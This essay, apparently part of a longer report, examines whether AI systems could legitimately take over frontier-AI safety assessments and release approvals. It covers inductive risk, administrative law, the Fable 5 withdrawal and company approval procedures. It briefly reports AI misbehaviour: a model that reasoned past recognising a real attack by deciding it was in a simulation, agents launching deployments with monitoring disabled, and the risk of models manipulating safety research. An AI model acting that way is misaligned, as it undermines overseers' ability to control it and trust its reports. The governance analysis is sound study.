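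This argument comes closest, of those from legitimacy, to requiring people to do safety work themselves. An officer can refuse to sign a false assessment only if he can tell that it is false, and a researcher can't blow the whistle on tests she never saw. People wouldn't have to do all the work, but enough of them would have to see it up close. They would also need to be able to refuse without ruinous consequences. Yao observes that an option to refuse means little if using it brings delay, suspicion or exclusion.

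### Could an algorithm be the fairer official?

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr take the other side in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), arguing that American agencies could lawfully use machine learning for many decisions because it fits existing doctrines better than critics assume. Officials get tired, hold prejudices and treat similar cases differently. An algorithm can be more consistent, and outsiders may find it easier to inspect and contest than a bureaucracy. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that a fault in an algorithm may also be easier to correct than a fault in a person.

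Engin and colleagues call this the strongest objection to their view and accept most of it. They reply that these gains improve what the system does but don't change who answers for it. This concedes a lot, because proceduralists care whether people can contest decisions, and an applicant who can rerun an algorithm with corrected data may have more power to do that than one who gets a letter of refusal from an official.

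The systems Coglianese and Lehr had in mind mostly predict one thing, such as whether a company is likely to break a rule. An AI agent that reads a safety assessment and decides whether to allow a release is harder to inspect and may not give the same answer twice. Consistency can also do damage, since a flawed system can repeat the same error in every case.

Another reply is that the people who write the rules have already made the decision, and the machine only applies them. Coglianese and Lehr make a version of this point about the law. People must state a learning algorithm's goal with mathematical precision, they argue, so the algorithm may have less discretion than an official required by statute to act in the public interest.

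When legislators write a rule and a machine applies it, how much the machine decides depends on the rule. If a law blocks any model that scores above 0.80 on a certain virology test, whoever chose 0.80 has made the decision, and the machine only has to compare two numbers. But if the law blocks any model whose dangers outweigh its benefits, the machine decides every case the legislators didn't foresee. Decisions about the most capable models tend to need this kind of discretion, as Anthropic's judgment calls on Claude Mythos Preview suggest.

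### Lessons from administrative law

Congress already delegates decisions to agencies that know more than it does and that may drift from the purpose it gave them. Caputo argues that delegating to AI raises a similar problem, and that administrative law, which governs such agencies, offers some conditions for dealing with it.

Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit when it delegates major questions. The agency has to consider the whole record and give its true reasons, because courts reject justifications invented afterwards. When it makes rules, it generally has to notify the people affected and consider their comments. Judges can check whether the agency did these things even if they can't tell whether its decision was right.

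Caputo applies the conditions to two AI safety tasks. An AI system could work out the thresholds at which a developer must run a full risk evaluation if it had clear guidance and followed a set process, but an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the result. An AI could also decide how to divide a limited budget for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It would have to explain the allocation, and a person would need to approve only very large shifts. Caputo suggests that humans might need to design or closely oversee the most important choices, such as the thresholds for critical risks.

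The comparison with agencies has limits. Congress can cut an agency's budget and question the people who run it. Judges can demand reasons from an AI, but its stated reasons may not be its real ones. Caputo hopes that research into how AI systems reason will eventually reveal more about them than anyone can learn about officials. If it does, courts might be able to review an AI regulator more closely than a human one.

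These conditions also assume that the body handing over a decision had the right to make it. Congress gets that right from the Constitution and elections, but a company that lets an AI approve its releases has no such mandate to pass on.

### Do people accept AI decisions?

Several experiments have tested whether people are less willing to accept decisions made by an AI. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) described different ways of making EU policy to 572 people. The participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the quality of the process and results about as highly when politicians worked with AI as when politicians worked alone, but thought that politicians working alone, as they do now, gave citizens more of a say.

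In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people rated court proceedings as fairer with a human judge than with an AI judge. But the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret. The gap also seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine couldn't understand the parties.

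That last finding is a problem for the legitimacy argument. If people distrust AI judges because they expect more errors, their objection is about competence, and it should fade as AI improves. The experiments also measure only whether people regard a decision as legitimate, and people can be wrong about whether a decision-maker has the right to rule.

Many people don't trust human decision-makers either. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people in the US, which YouGov carried out in late 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 20 percent trusted the federal government and 43 percent trusted independent experts. The survey asked only about human institutions, so it doesn't show whether people would trust an AI more or less than these institutions. The results suggest that many people would not be reassured to hear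 that a company executive had approved a model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

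Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The company said the letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, pointed out that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

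The withdrawal passes a simple test of whether a human was in charge. According to the legal website Just Security, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order. He serves an elected president, so voters could in principle trace the order back to their own choice.

The order does badly on the conditions from administrative law. The government didn't publish it or the reasons for it, and the letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from everywhere. The department also treated answering a user's prompt as an export of the model's technology, though the user never receives the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch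 for Frontier AI*, called the authority "plausible" but found the facts unclear.

Few of those affected could contest the decision. Anthropic could negotiate with the government or sue it, and chose to comply while objecting publicly. Customers had no hearing, although Legion Legaltech filed a lawsuit on 23 June. Foreign users abroad had the least say, because they could not vote against the government whose order targeted them. The order also fails Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's test, because an American official would never be subject to a ban on foreign nationals.

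Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after its own review. Anthropic restored the models the next day.

The order may still have been right. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that it may have reflected a real cybersecurity concern, and officials sometimes have good reason not to describe a weakness that attackers could use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was right. So the secrecy is a problem for instrumentalists as well, because they can't judge an authority by results they can't find out.

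An AI regulator could have done better on several of these points by applying a published threshold, giving reasons within minutes and hearing objections from every customer who wanted to make one. But it could not have resigned, lost an election or faced questions as a person with something at stake. Human authority is valuable because it allows these forms of accountability, but only if people can find out enough to use them, which remains hard. In June the president had issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary" framework for the most capable models, and four months later the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that it was unclear even which models it covered.

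Most proposed remedies concern procedure. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, from the Center for American Progress, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but asks for disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, would put the burden of proof on the government, which would need a written determination and an independently validated finding to restrict a model. The restriction would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. An AI could do much of the technical work under either plan.

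### Is an executive's approval legitimate because it is human?

Companies normally need no public mandate to sell things, because the law lets them and customers choose whether to buy. But a catastrophe caused by an AI model would also hurt people who never used it and never agreed to the risk. A company's right to risk its own money doesn't obviously give it a right to put those people at risk.

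Engin and colleagues think that private companies cannot legitimately exercise governing authority, because they ultimately answer to shareholders instead of citizens. If approving a dangerous model counts as governing, then an executive's approval isn't legitimate, and handing the decision to an AI system would not make it less legitimate. A public body with the right to refuse approval would help. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

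Developers have also tried asking the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model's behaviour, and trained a model on the result. This model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing.

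OpenAI tried something similar a year later. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. The company compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and AI systems drafted possible changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

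These exercises gave the public some influence over how models behave, which is more than most companies offer. But the companies chose the participants and kept the final decision. OpenAI never checked its final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". Neither exercise covered whether a model should be released or how much risk was acceptable. A public panel would share authority over releases only if the company had to obey the panel's refusal to approve one, and neither company has offered that.

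## Which value choices are made inside technical safety research?

A public panel or company officer deciding whether to release an AI system relies on a safety assessment. If researchers supply only the facts and the decision-maker supplies the values, AI could take over the research and leave only the value choices to people. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the work can be divided this way.

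### How strong must the evidence be?

The best-known argument that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner thought that others had reached this conclusion by weak arguments. For example, they pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study, and critics replied that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner focused instead on how scientists accept hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

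Philosophers now call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". The claim that a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon carries this risk, as does the claim about the drug. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

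In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will mislead either the doctor or the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each of them can decide based on how bad they think a mistake would be.

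Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.5 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5 percent, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, which leaves it unclear what they are reporting. He admitted that the difficulties with his own view might be fatal, but thought Rudner's view would still fail.

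Jeffrey's division of labour would still suit AI safety well if it worked. AI systems would estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous, and people would decide what to do about it.

### Setting a limit for release

Jeffrey's examples use a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the best total. To apply it to a release, let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the cost of releasing a dangerous model and W the cost of withholding a safe one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of p × C, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. The developer should release if

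p × C < (1 − p) × W, or equivalently, p < W / (W + C).

Suppose AI agents estimate a 0.5 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and nobody disputes the estimate. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one should accept a risk of up to 1 percent, and so should release it. Someone who thinks it would be 999 times as bad should accept only 0.1 percent, and so should withhold it. Part of that ratio is factual, since an AI could estimate how many people a dangerous model might kill. But no test can establish how many delayed medical treatments would be as bad as those deaths.

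The choice of decision rule is also a value choice. Under minimax, a more cautious rule, people pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If C is larger than W, minimax rules out the release for any p above zero. Jeffrey thought this far too cautious as a general policy, but he allowed that it might suit some decisions and said that nobody had explained which. The decision whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

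People also have to decide which harms to count. Developers often assess marginal risk, the risk their models add to the risk other companies' models already pose. Suppose C is 999 times W, but rivals' models would cause 90 percent of the harm anyway. Counting only the added harm cuts C to about 100 times W and raises the limit to about 1 percent, so the same estimate of 0.5 percent supports release. If rivals would also have supplied most of the benefits, W also falls, which lowers the limit again. Developers use marginal risk widely but inconsistently, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

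### Verbal ratings and judgment calls

Developers rarely publish p or the ratio. They mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and treat capability as a stand-in for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 0 percent on whether it stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for it. Thresholds across the industry were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* appeared in September 2026.

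Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives its conclusions in words. It rates the risk from automated research and development as "very low", the risk from sabotage by the company's own models as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A word like "low" mixes an estimate of the probability with an opinion about how much probability is tolerable. Readers who would tolerate more or less risk can't recover the estimate from the word, so they can't apply their own thresholds to it, as Jeffrey's doctor and vet do.

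Anthropic also concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because it kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. That is a claim about W in the calculation. Someone who doubts that the world benefits much from having Anthropic at the frontier would set W lower and get a stricter limit.

The "very low" rating for automated research shows how little evidence can support such a conclusion. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR, which evaluates AI models, saw additional non-public material. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately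 supported its conclusion. The opinions of 16 colleagues might be plenty of evidence for launching a new feature, but Rudner's question is whether they are enough to rule out a catastrophe.

Anthropic has since changed its position on this threshold. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, the company said in a November 2026 filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on expected progress and overall acceleration, not on the observed capabilities of its current models.

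Anthropic has made similar judgment calls about biology. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but considered this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. In September it made the same decision for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. In the same document, it raised its misalignment rating to "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic therefore treated uncertainty as a reason to raise the misalignment rating, but not as enough to conclude that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Both decisions may be reasonable, but the test results alone don't determine either.

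### Choices made before anyone estimates the risk

The value choices described so far come after the estimate of p, so a developer could in principle publish the estimate and let others make them. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that involving others at that stage is too late. Scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, and people who see only the final number never learn about those risks.

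Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts, assembled at the paper industry's request, couldn't agree and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count. Pathologists may leave the public exposed to a poison if they call every borderline growth harmless, or impose needless costs on industry if they call them all tumours. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other damage that revealed the dose.

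The choice of how to interpret the data mattered even more. Countries that assumed dioxin was harmless below some dose allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that didn't. The study couldn't show which assumption was right because, with only 50 female rats at each dose, it could not have detected one extra case of cancer per hundred rats.

Douglas thinks values matter only for deciding which mistakes to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt. They can't replace evidence, so wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. According to Dressel, many specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science. Dressel examines whether inductive risk refutes that ideal in principle.

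Safety researchers make value choices from the start, because they can't test for every danger and have to choose which threats to cover. Anthropic's February report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. The company included sabotage partly to gain early experience with problems it expects to face later. If a developer leaves a danger off the list, nobody estimates its probability, and the model may look safer than it is.

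Researchers testing a model for a dangerous ability have to decide how hard to try to bring it out. A model may fail a task because it can't do it, or because the testers gave it poor tools and too few attempts. METR's account of the Opus 4.6 assessment mentions what the model might do within three months given "modest scaffolding or tooling improvements" (scaffolding is the software built around a model to help it act). Attackers may make more than modest improvements, but testing with unlimited effort would never end, so someone has to decide how determined an attacker to assume.

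Deciding when to stop testing involves a similar choice. If a model completes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. To show that it fails less than 0.1 percent of the time, they need about 3,000 trials. Even the 95 percent level is a convention, and Rudner quotes a statistician who found "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when its inputs look like a test.

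Some transcripts are as ambiguous as the rat livers. During one evaluation, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real. According to Anthropic, it then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes this account and describes it as a model reasoning past its own correct conclusion. Another reader might call it an honest mistake by a system that spends much of its time in simulations. A researcher who classifies it as "confusion" rather than "recklessness" will report a safer model.

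Finally, the developer decides what to leave out of the published version. Anthropic
removed passages from its 2025 pilot risk report that would make misuse easier, and commercially sensitive ones if it thought the public benefit didn't justify revealing them. It gave the full text to METR and an internal review team and asked both to comment on the redactions. Their review is a useful check, but Anthropic still decided how to weigh its commercial interests against the public's interest in knowing.

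Developers keep making such choices after release. In August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms, while still barring riskier work such as virology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Douglas points out that a better test can reduce both false alarms and misses, but that with any given test, fewer false alarms mean more misses. A developer can therefore block fewer requests by building a more accurate filter or by accepting more danger, and the 85 percent figure alone doesn't show which Anthropic did.

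### Can people fix the values in advance?

People can stay in charge of these choices without doing the research themselves by writing the values down first. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds for AI developers. It bases the misuse thresholds on expected harm, so a developer would compare its estimate with a limit everyone already knew. It offers a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though with large uncertainties. For biological weapons, it still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of making one.

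The same values could guide the earlier choices. If people told an AI system that releasing a dangerous model was 999 times as bad as withholding a safe one, it could work out how many trials to run, how much to spend on bringing out hidden abilities and how readily to treat an unclear transcript as suspicious. Douglas's argument therefore shows that whoever reads the slides has to apply somebody's values, but not that the reader must be a person, since an AI could apply values that people had given it.

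An AI could also leave the choices open, as Jeffrey wanted, by reporting several estimates. It might put p at 0.05 percent if the odd transcripts record confusion and at 0.5 percent if they record deception. Ten such yes-or-no choices would produce 1,024 estimates, too many for people to read. The AI could report only the choices that push p across the limit, but people would have to set the limit first.

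If this approach works, it leaves people little to do. Whoever has the standing to set the values might spend a few days a year setting the ratio, listing the threats and deciding how to treat doubt. Someone would also have to check that the AI had applied those choices honestly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because they might manipulate it. Meeting those standards could take a lot of checking, but only while people distrust the AI.

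### When the written values run out

Anthropic's own policy suggests that nobody has yet written the values down in full. One of its tests for automated AI research requires the rate of AI progress to double, but someone must then judge whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The policy also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

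More detailed rules may not be enough. In the mid-1980s pathologists adopted a new system meant to make the categories of rat liver changes clearer, and the seven experts who voted in 1990 were using it. People often discover what they think a rule should cover only when they meet a case it doesn't settle, and new AI models keep producing such cases. Probably no one had written a rule for a model whose own reasoning led it to conclude that a real environment was simulated.

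On this view, people have to join the research because that is where they find out what their values require. But people who can reinterpret a rule can also weaken it when it becomes inconvenient. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons. Previously a model crossed it by significantly helping attackers, but now it has to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, and that Anthropic's system card wrongly called the change a clarification when the policy itself called it a revision (Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.8*). Two weeks after the new version took effect, Anthropic published its judgment that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. The company may have learned that the old wording covered the wrong cases, but outsiders can't easily tell that from backsliding.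 An AI bound by the old wording could not have reinterpreted it this way, though a company that trains the AI can also change its instructions.

Human judgment isn't especially reliable here either. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, where people have little besides their own thinking to check an answer against. He notes that experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Deciding what should count as deception seems to be at least partly conceptual. Two careful people may read the same transcript and disagree, as the pathologists did. Such disagreement is useful to a decision-maker, who would otherwise see one number and assume the evidence was clear.

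The written values seem most likely to be enough for measurements that testers repeat from model to model, and least likely for new kinds of behaviour. That limits how much human work is needed. If AI agents reviewed 10,000 transcripts and found 200 that the existing rules don't settle, one person could read those in about 17 hours, at five minutes each. Having two people read them separately, to expose disagreements, would take about 33 hours in total. The agents could then use these rulings, so fewer cases would be unsettled for the next model unless it behaved in new ways.

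The agents would also have cleared the other 9,800 transcripts, so people would need to read a sample of those. They would have to help choose the threats and design the tests too, because if a test is never run, there are no transcripts from it to flag. They would need the skill to follow what a model was doing and the confidence to overrule the agents' reading of it. This work would ordinarily count as research, but a handful of people could do it for a model that thousands of agents had tested.

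## What do laws and company policies require of the person who approves?

Someone will read the 200 unsettled transcripts, or open the logs behind a risk assessment, only if they want to or a rule requires it. A rule on approval may require only a signature. It can also specify who signs and what they must look at first, or set a penalty for a bad decision. The rules for frontier models mostly specify which company is responsible, sometimes specify who signs, and leave the amount of checking to the company.

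### Anthropic's approval procedure

Anthropic describes its approval procedure in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that took effect on 8 July 2026. Its leaders formally approve the risk report, which appears every three to six months. The report covers all the company's released models together, plus any models used only in-house that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

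The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then comment, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the comments for "final review and approval", so they see the objections as well as the conclusions. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop or deploy models.

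The two approvers send the report, with the internal comments and their decisions, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested and the trust as having the power to elect most of the board. The board is closer to management, since the chief executive sits on it and the company's president chairs it. In Bovens's terms, the board and the trust are a forum that can question the approvers, but the approvers don't normally need their consent.

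Executives need explicit approval of the report from both the board and the trust when the argument from marginal risk, that competitors' models would cause much of the harm anyway, plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. This requirement is sensible because executives racing against other companies are badly placed to judge how far those companies' actions excuse their own.

But Anthropic doesn't define a major role or say who decides whether the argument played one. The argument clearly played a major role in the earlier example, where counting only the added harm turned a refusal into a release. Its role would be harder to judge if a report called the risk low in its own right and mentioned competitors only in support. The executives who wrote "low" might sincerely believe that they had not relied on the argument about competitors at all.

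Individual releases get a lighter procedure. Risk reports don't come out with each new model, and under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions. If a new public model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of it. If a model used only in-house poses significantly greater risks, the company has 30 days to publish one. The policy doesn't require the chief executive, the board or the trust to approve a launch between two risk reports, though they may do so in practice.

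Besides their role in the approval, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic limits this concentration of power by requiring the board to approve policy changes after consulting the trust, and by letting staff report violations to someone else, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer. At least 200 employees also receive the full risk report, so many people who know the work could notice a false statement in it. Until July 2026, the company promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

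Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what "final review" involves. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the approvers to open a log, repeat a test or record their reasons. About once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, but this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An approver who had read only the report's summary would therefore pass.

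Approvers have a lot to read. In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the chapter on misaligned models is built around eight numbered claims, two of which have subclaims. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The approvers therefore receive an AI's opinion along with their colleagues' comments, and the approval procedure has no rule for how much weight to give it.

The policy also has no clause forbidding an AI from approving a report. The approvers are human because the policy assigns the decision to a chief executive and "a designated member of staff", which was enough when nobody would have thought of appointing anything other than a person.

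### When outsiders must review the report

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the published version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't properly judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can determine that the published version leaves out too much. The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

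The first condition has become hard to apply. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, only a day after saying in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the research is going.

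But the duty to get an outside review depends on a *model* crossing the threshold. Anthropic can meet the threshold through faster progress across many models, and then it isn't obvious which model, if any, has crossed it. On a literal reading, the company could meet the threshold without having to get the review. A more natural reading is that every leading model counts as highly capable once the company has met the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

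Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, the threshold at which it would need an outside reviewer, but it has sought some outside review anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

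Reviewers under this policy, including METR, have no power to stop anything. The executives have already approved the report when a reviewer receives it. The reviewer gets it within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days after that. METR published its review on 5 November, more than two months after the report. Anthropic says it may later require the review to be finished before the board and trust consider the report.

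Reviewers also depend on the company for information. METR let Anthropic remove non-public information from its review, but kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether the missing material mattered. In a broader assessment, METR examined how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, most of the decisive evidence in that assessment was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

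### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains, though the board can reverse that decision. OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that the board's safety and security committee could delay a launch until the company addressed the committee's concerns.

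Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that reaches a capability level the company considers critical. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The 2025 versions of the framework refer to councils and similar bodies and do not make any single officer the approver.

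These arrangements differ mainly in whom an outsider could question after something went wrong. At Anthropic, that would be two people in named posts. At OpenAI, it would be the chief executive, even if a deputy had signed, because the chief executive chose the deputy. At Google DeepMind, it would be a council, whose members could each blame the others. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, although a council has the advantage that one doubtful member can make the rest explain themselves.

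OpenAI's board has more formal power than Anthropic's in ordinary cases, because OpenAI's framework expressly allows the board to overturn the decision. How much this matters depends on how often directors review these decisions. None of the three companies specifies how closely the approver must examine the evidence, or what to do if AI wrote most of it.

### Which decisions would Anthropic reserve for people?

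Anthropic added language about its safety policy to its amended share-offering document of 2 November 2026. The company warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company also said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI agents take over more of its research, but it did not say which decisions.

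The wording commits Anthropic to very little, because the company is only considering a requirement, and "certain decisions" could mean every training run or only the release of a new flagship model. But the wording includes "review" as well as approval, so a signature alone would not be enough.

People may not be able to carry out the review. Anthropic also warned in its filing, as quoted by Zinner, that the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes" in ways that make them hard for any person or group to understand and control. A manager can't do much to review a process that nobody understands, even if they can approve it. If Anthropic reserves decisions for people, it will also have to keep the work behind those decisions understandable, perhaps by making agents use methods that people can follow even where other methods would be faster.

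Pistillo and colleagues suggest what a list of non-delegable decisions might contain:

- starting a costly training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- building further development on a particular version of a model
- pausing or delaying development, or approving it, on the basis of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

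Most of these decisions come well before a public release. Considering them is better than considering only launches, because a model used in-house can help train its successor and produce the evidence about that successor's safety. An officer who approves the launch is unlikely to discover that someone relaxed the monitoring six months earlier. Existing lists of research tasks also omit some of these decisions. One by Epoch AI, a research group, includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power, but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

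Pistillo and colleagues found that chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers and safety committees still make go/no-go decisions. They could not find a commitment about which of these decisions would stay with people however capable AI became. They want companies to publish a list of those decisions and to show that the approvers form their own judgment.

They also want companies to report every case in which an agent makes a decision reserved for people. Such cases are plausible, since OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A rule that only people may weaken monitoring needs technical enforcement, or an agent can break it before anyone is asked to approve the change.

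### Frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closest among the American state laws to regulating the approval itself. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they review their risk assessments and the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. This implies a review before release, but the developer chooses who conducts it and how.

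This gives a company's own promises some legal force. If a developer's framework said that its chief safety officer would personally read the test logs, the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million if the officer didn't read them. A signature would be enough if the framework said only that the officer "approves" each release, so a developer that wants to avoid penalties has a reason to promise less. Procedures outside the framework don't become enforceable in this way. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the policy's approval steps would not automatically be a breach of the law.

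SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If nobody at a company had read a risk assessment or looked at the evidence behind it, the company might struggle to persuade a judge that it was reasonable to call the risk low. But it might also argue that its AI agents had an excellent record, and the statute doesn't settle whether relying on them counts as reasonable.

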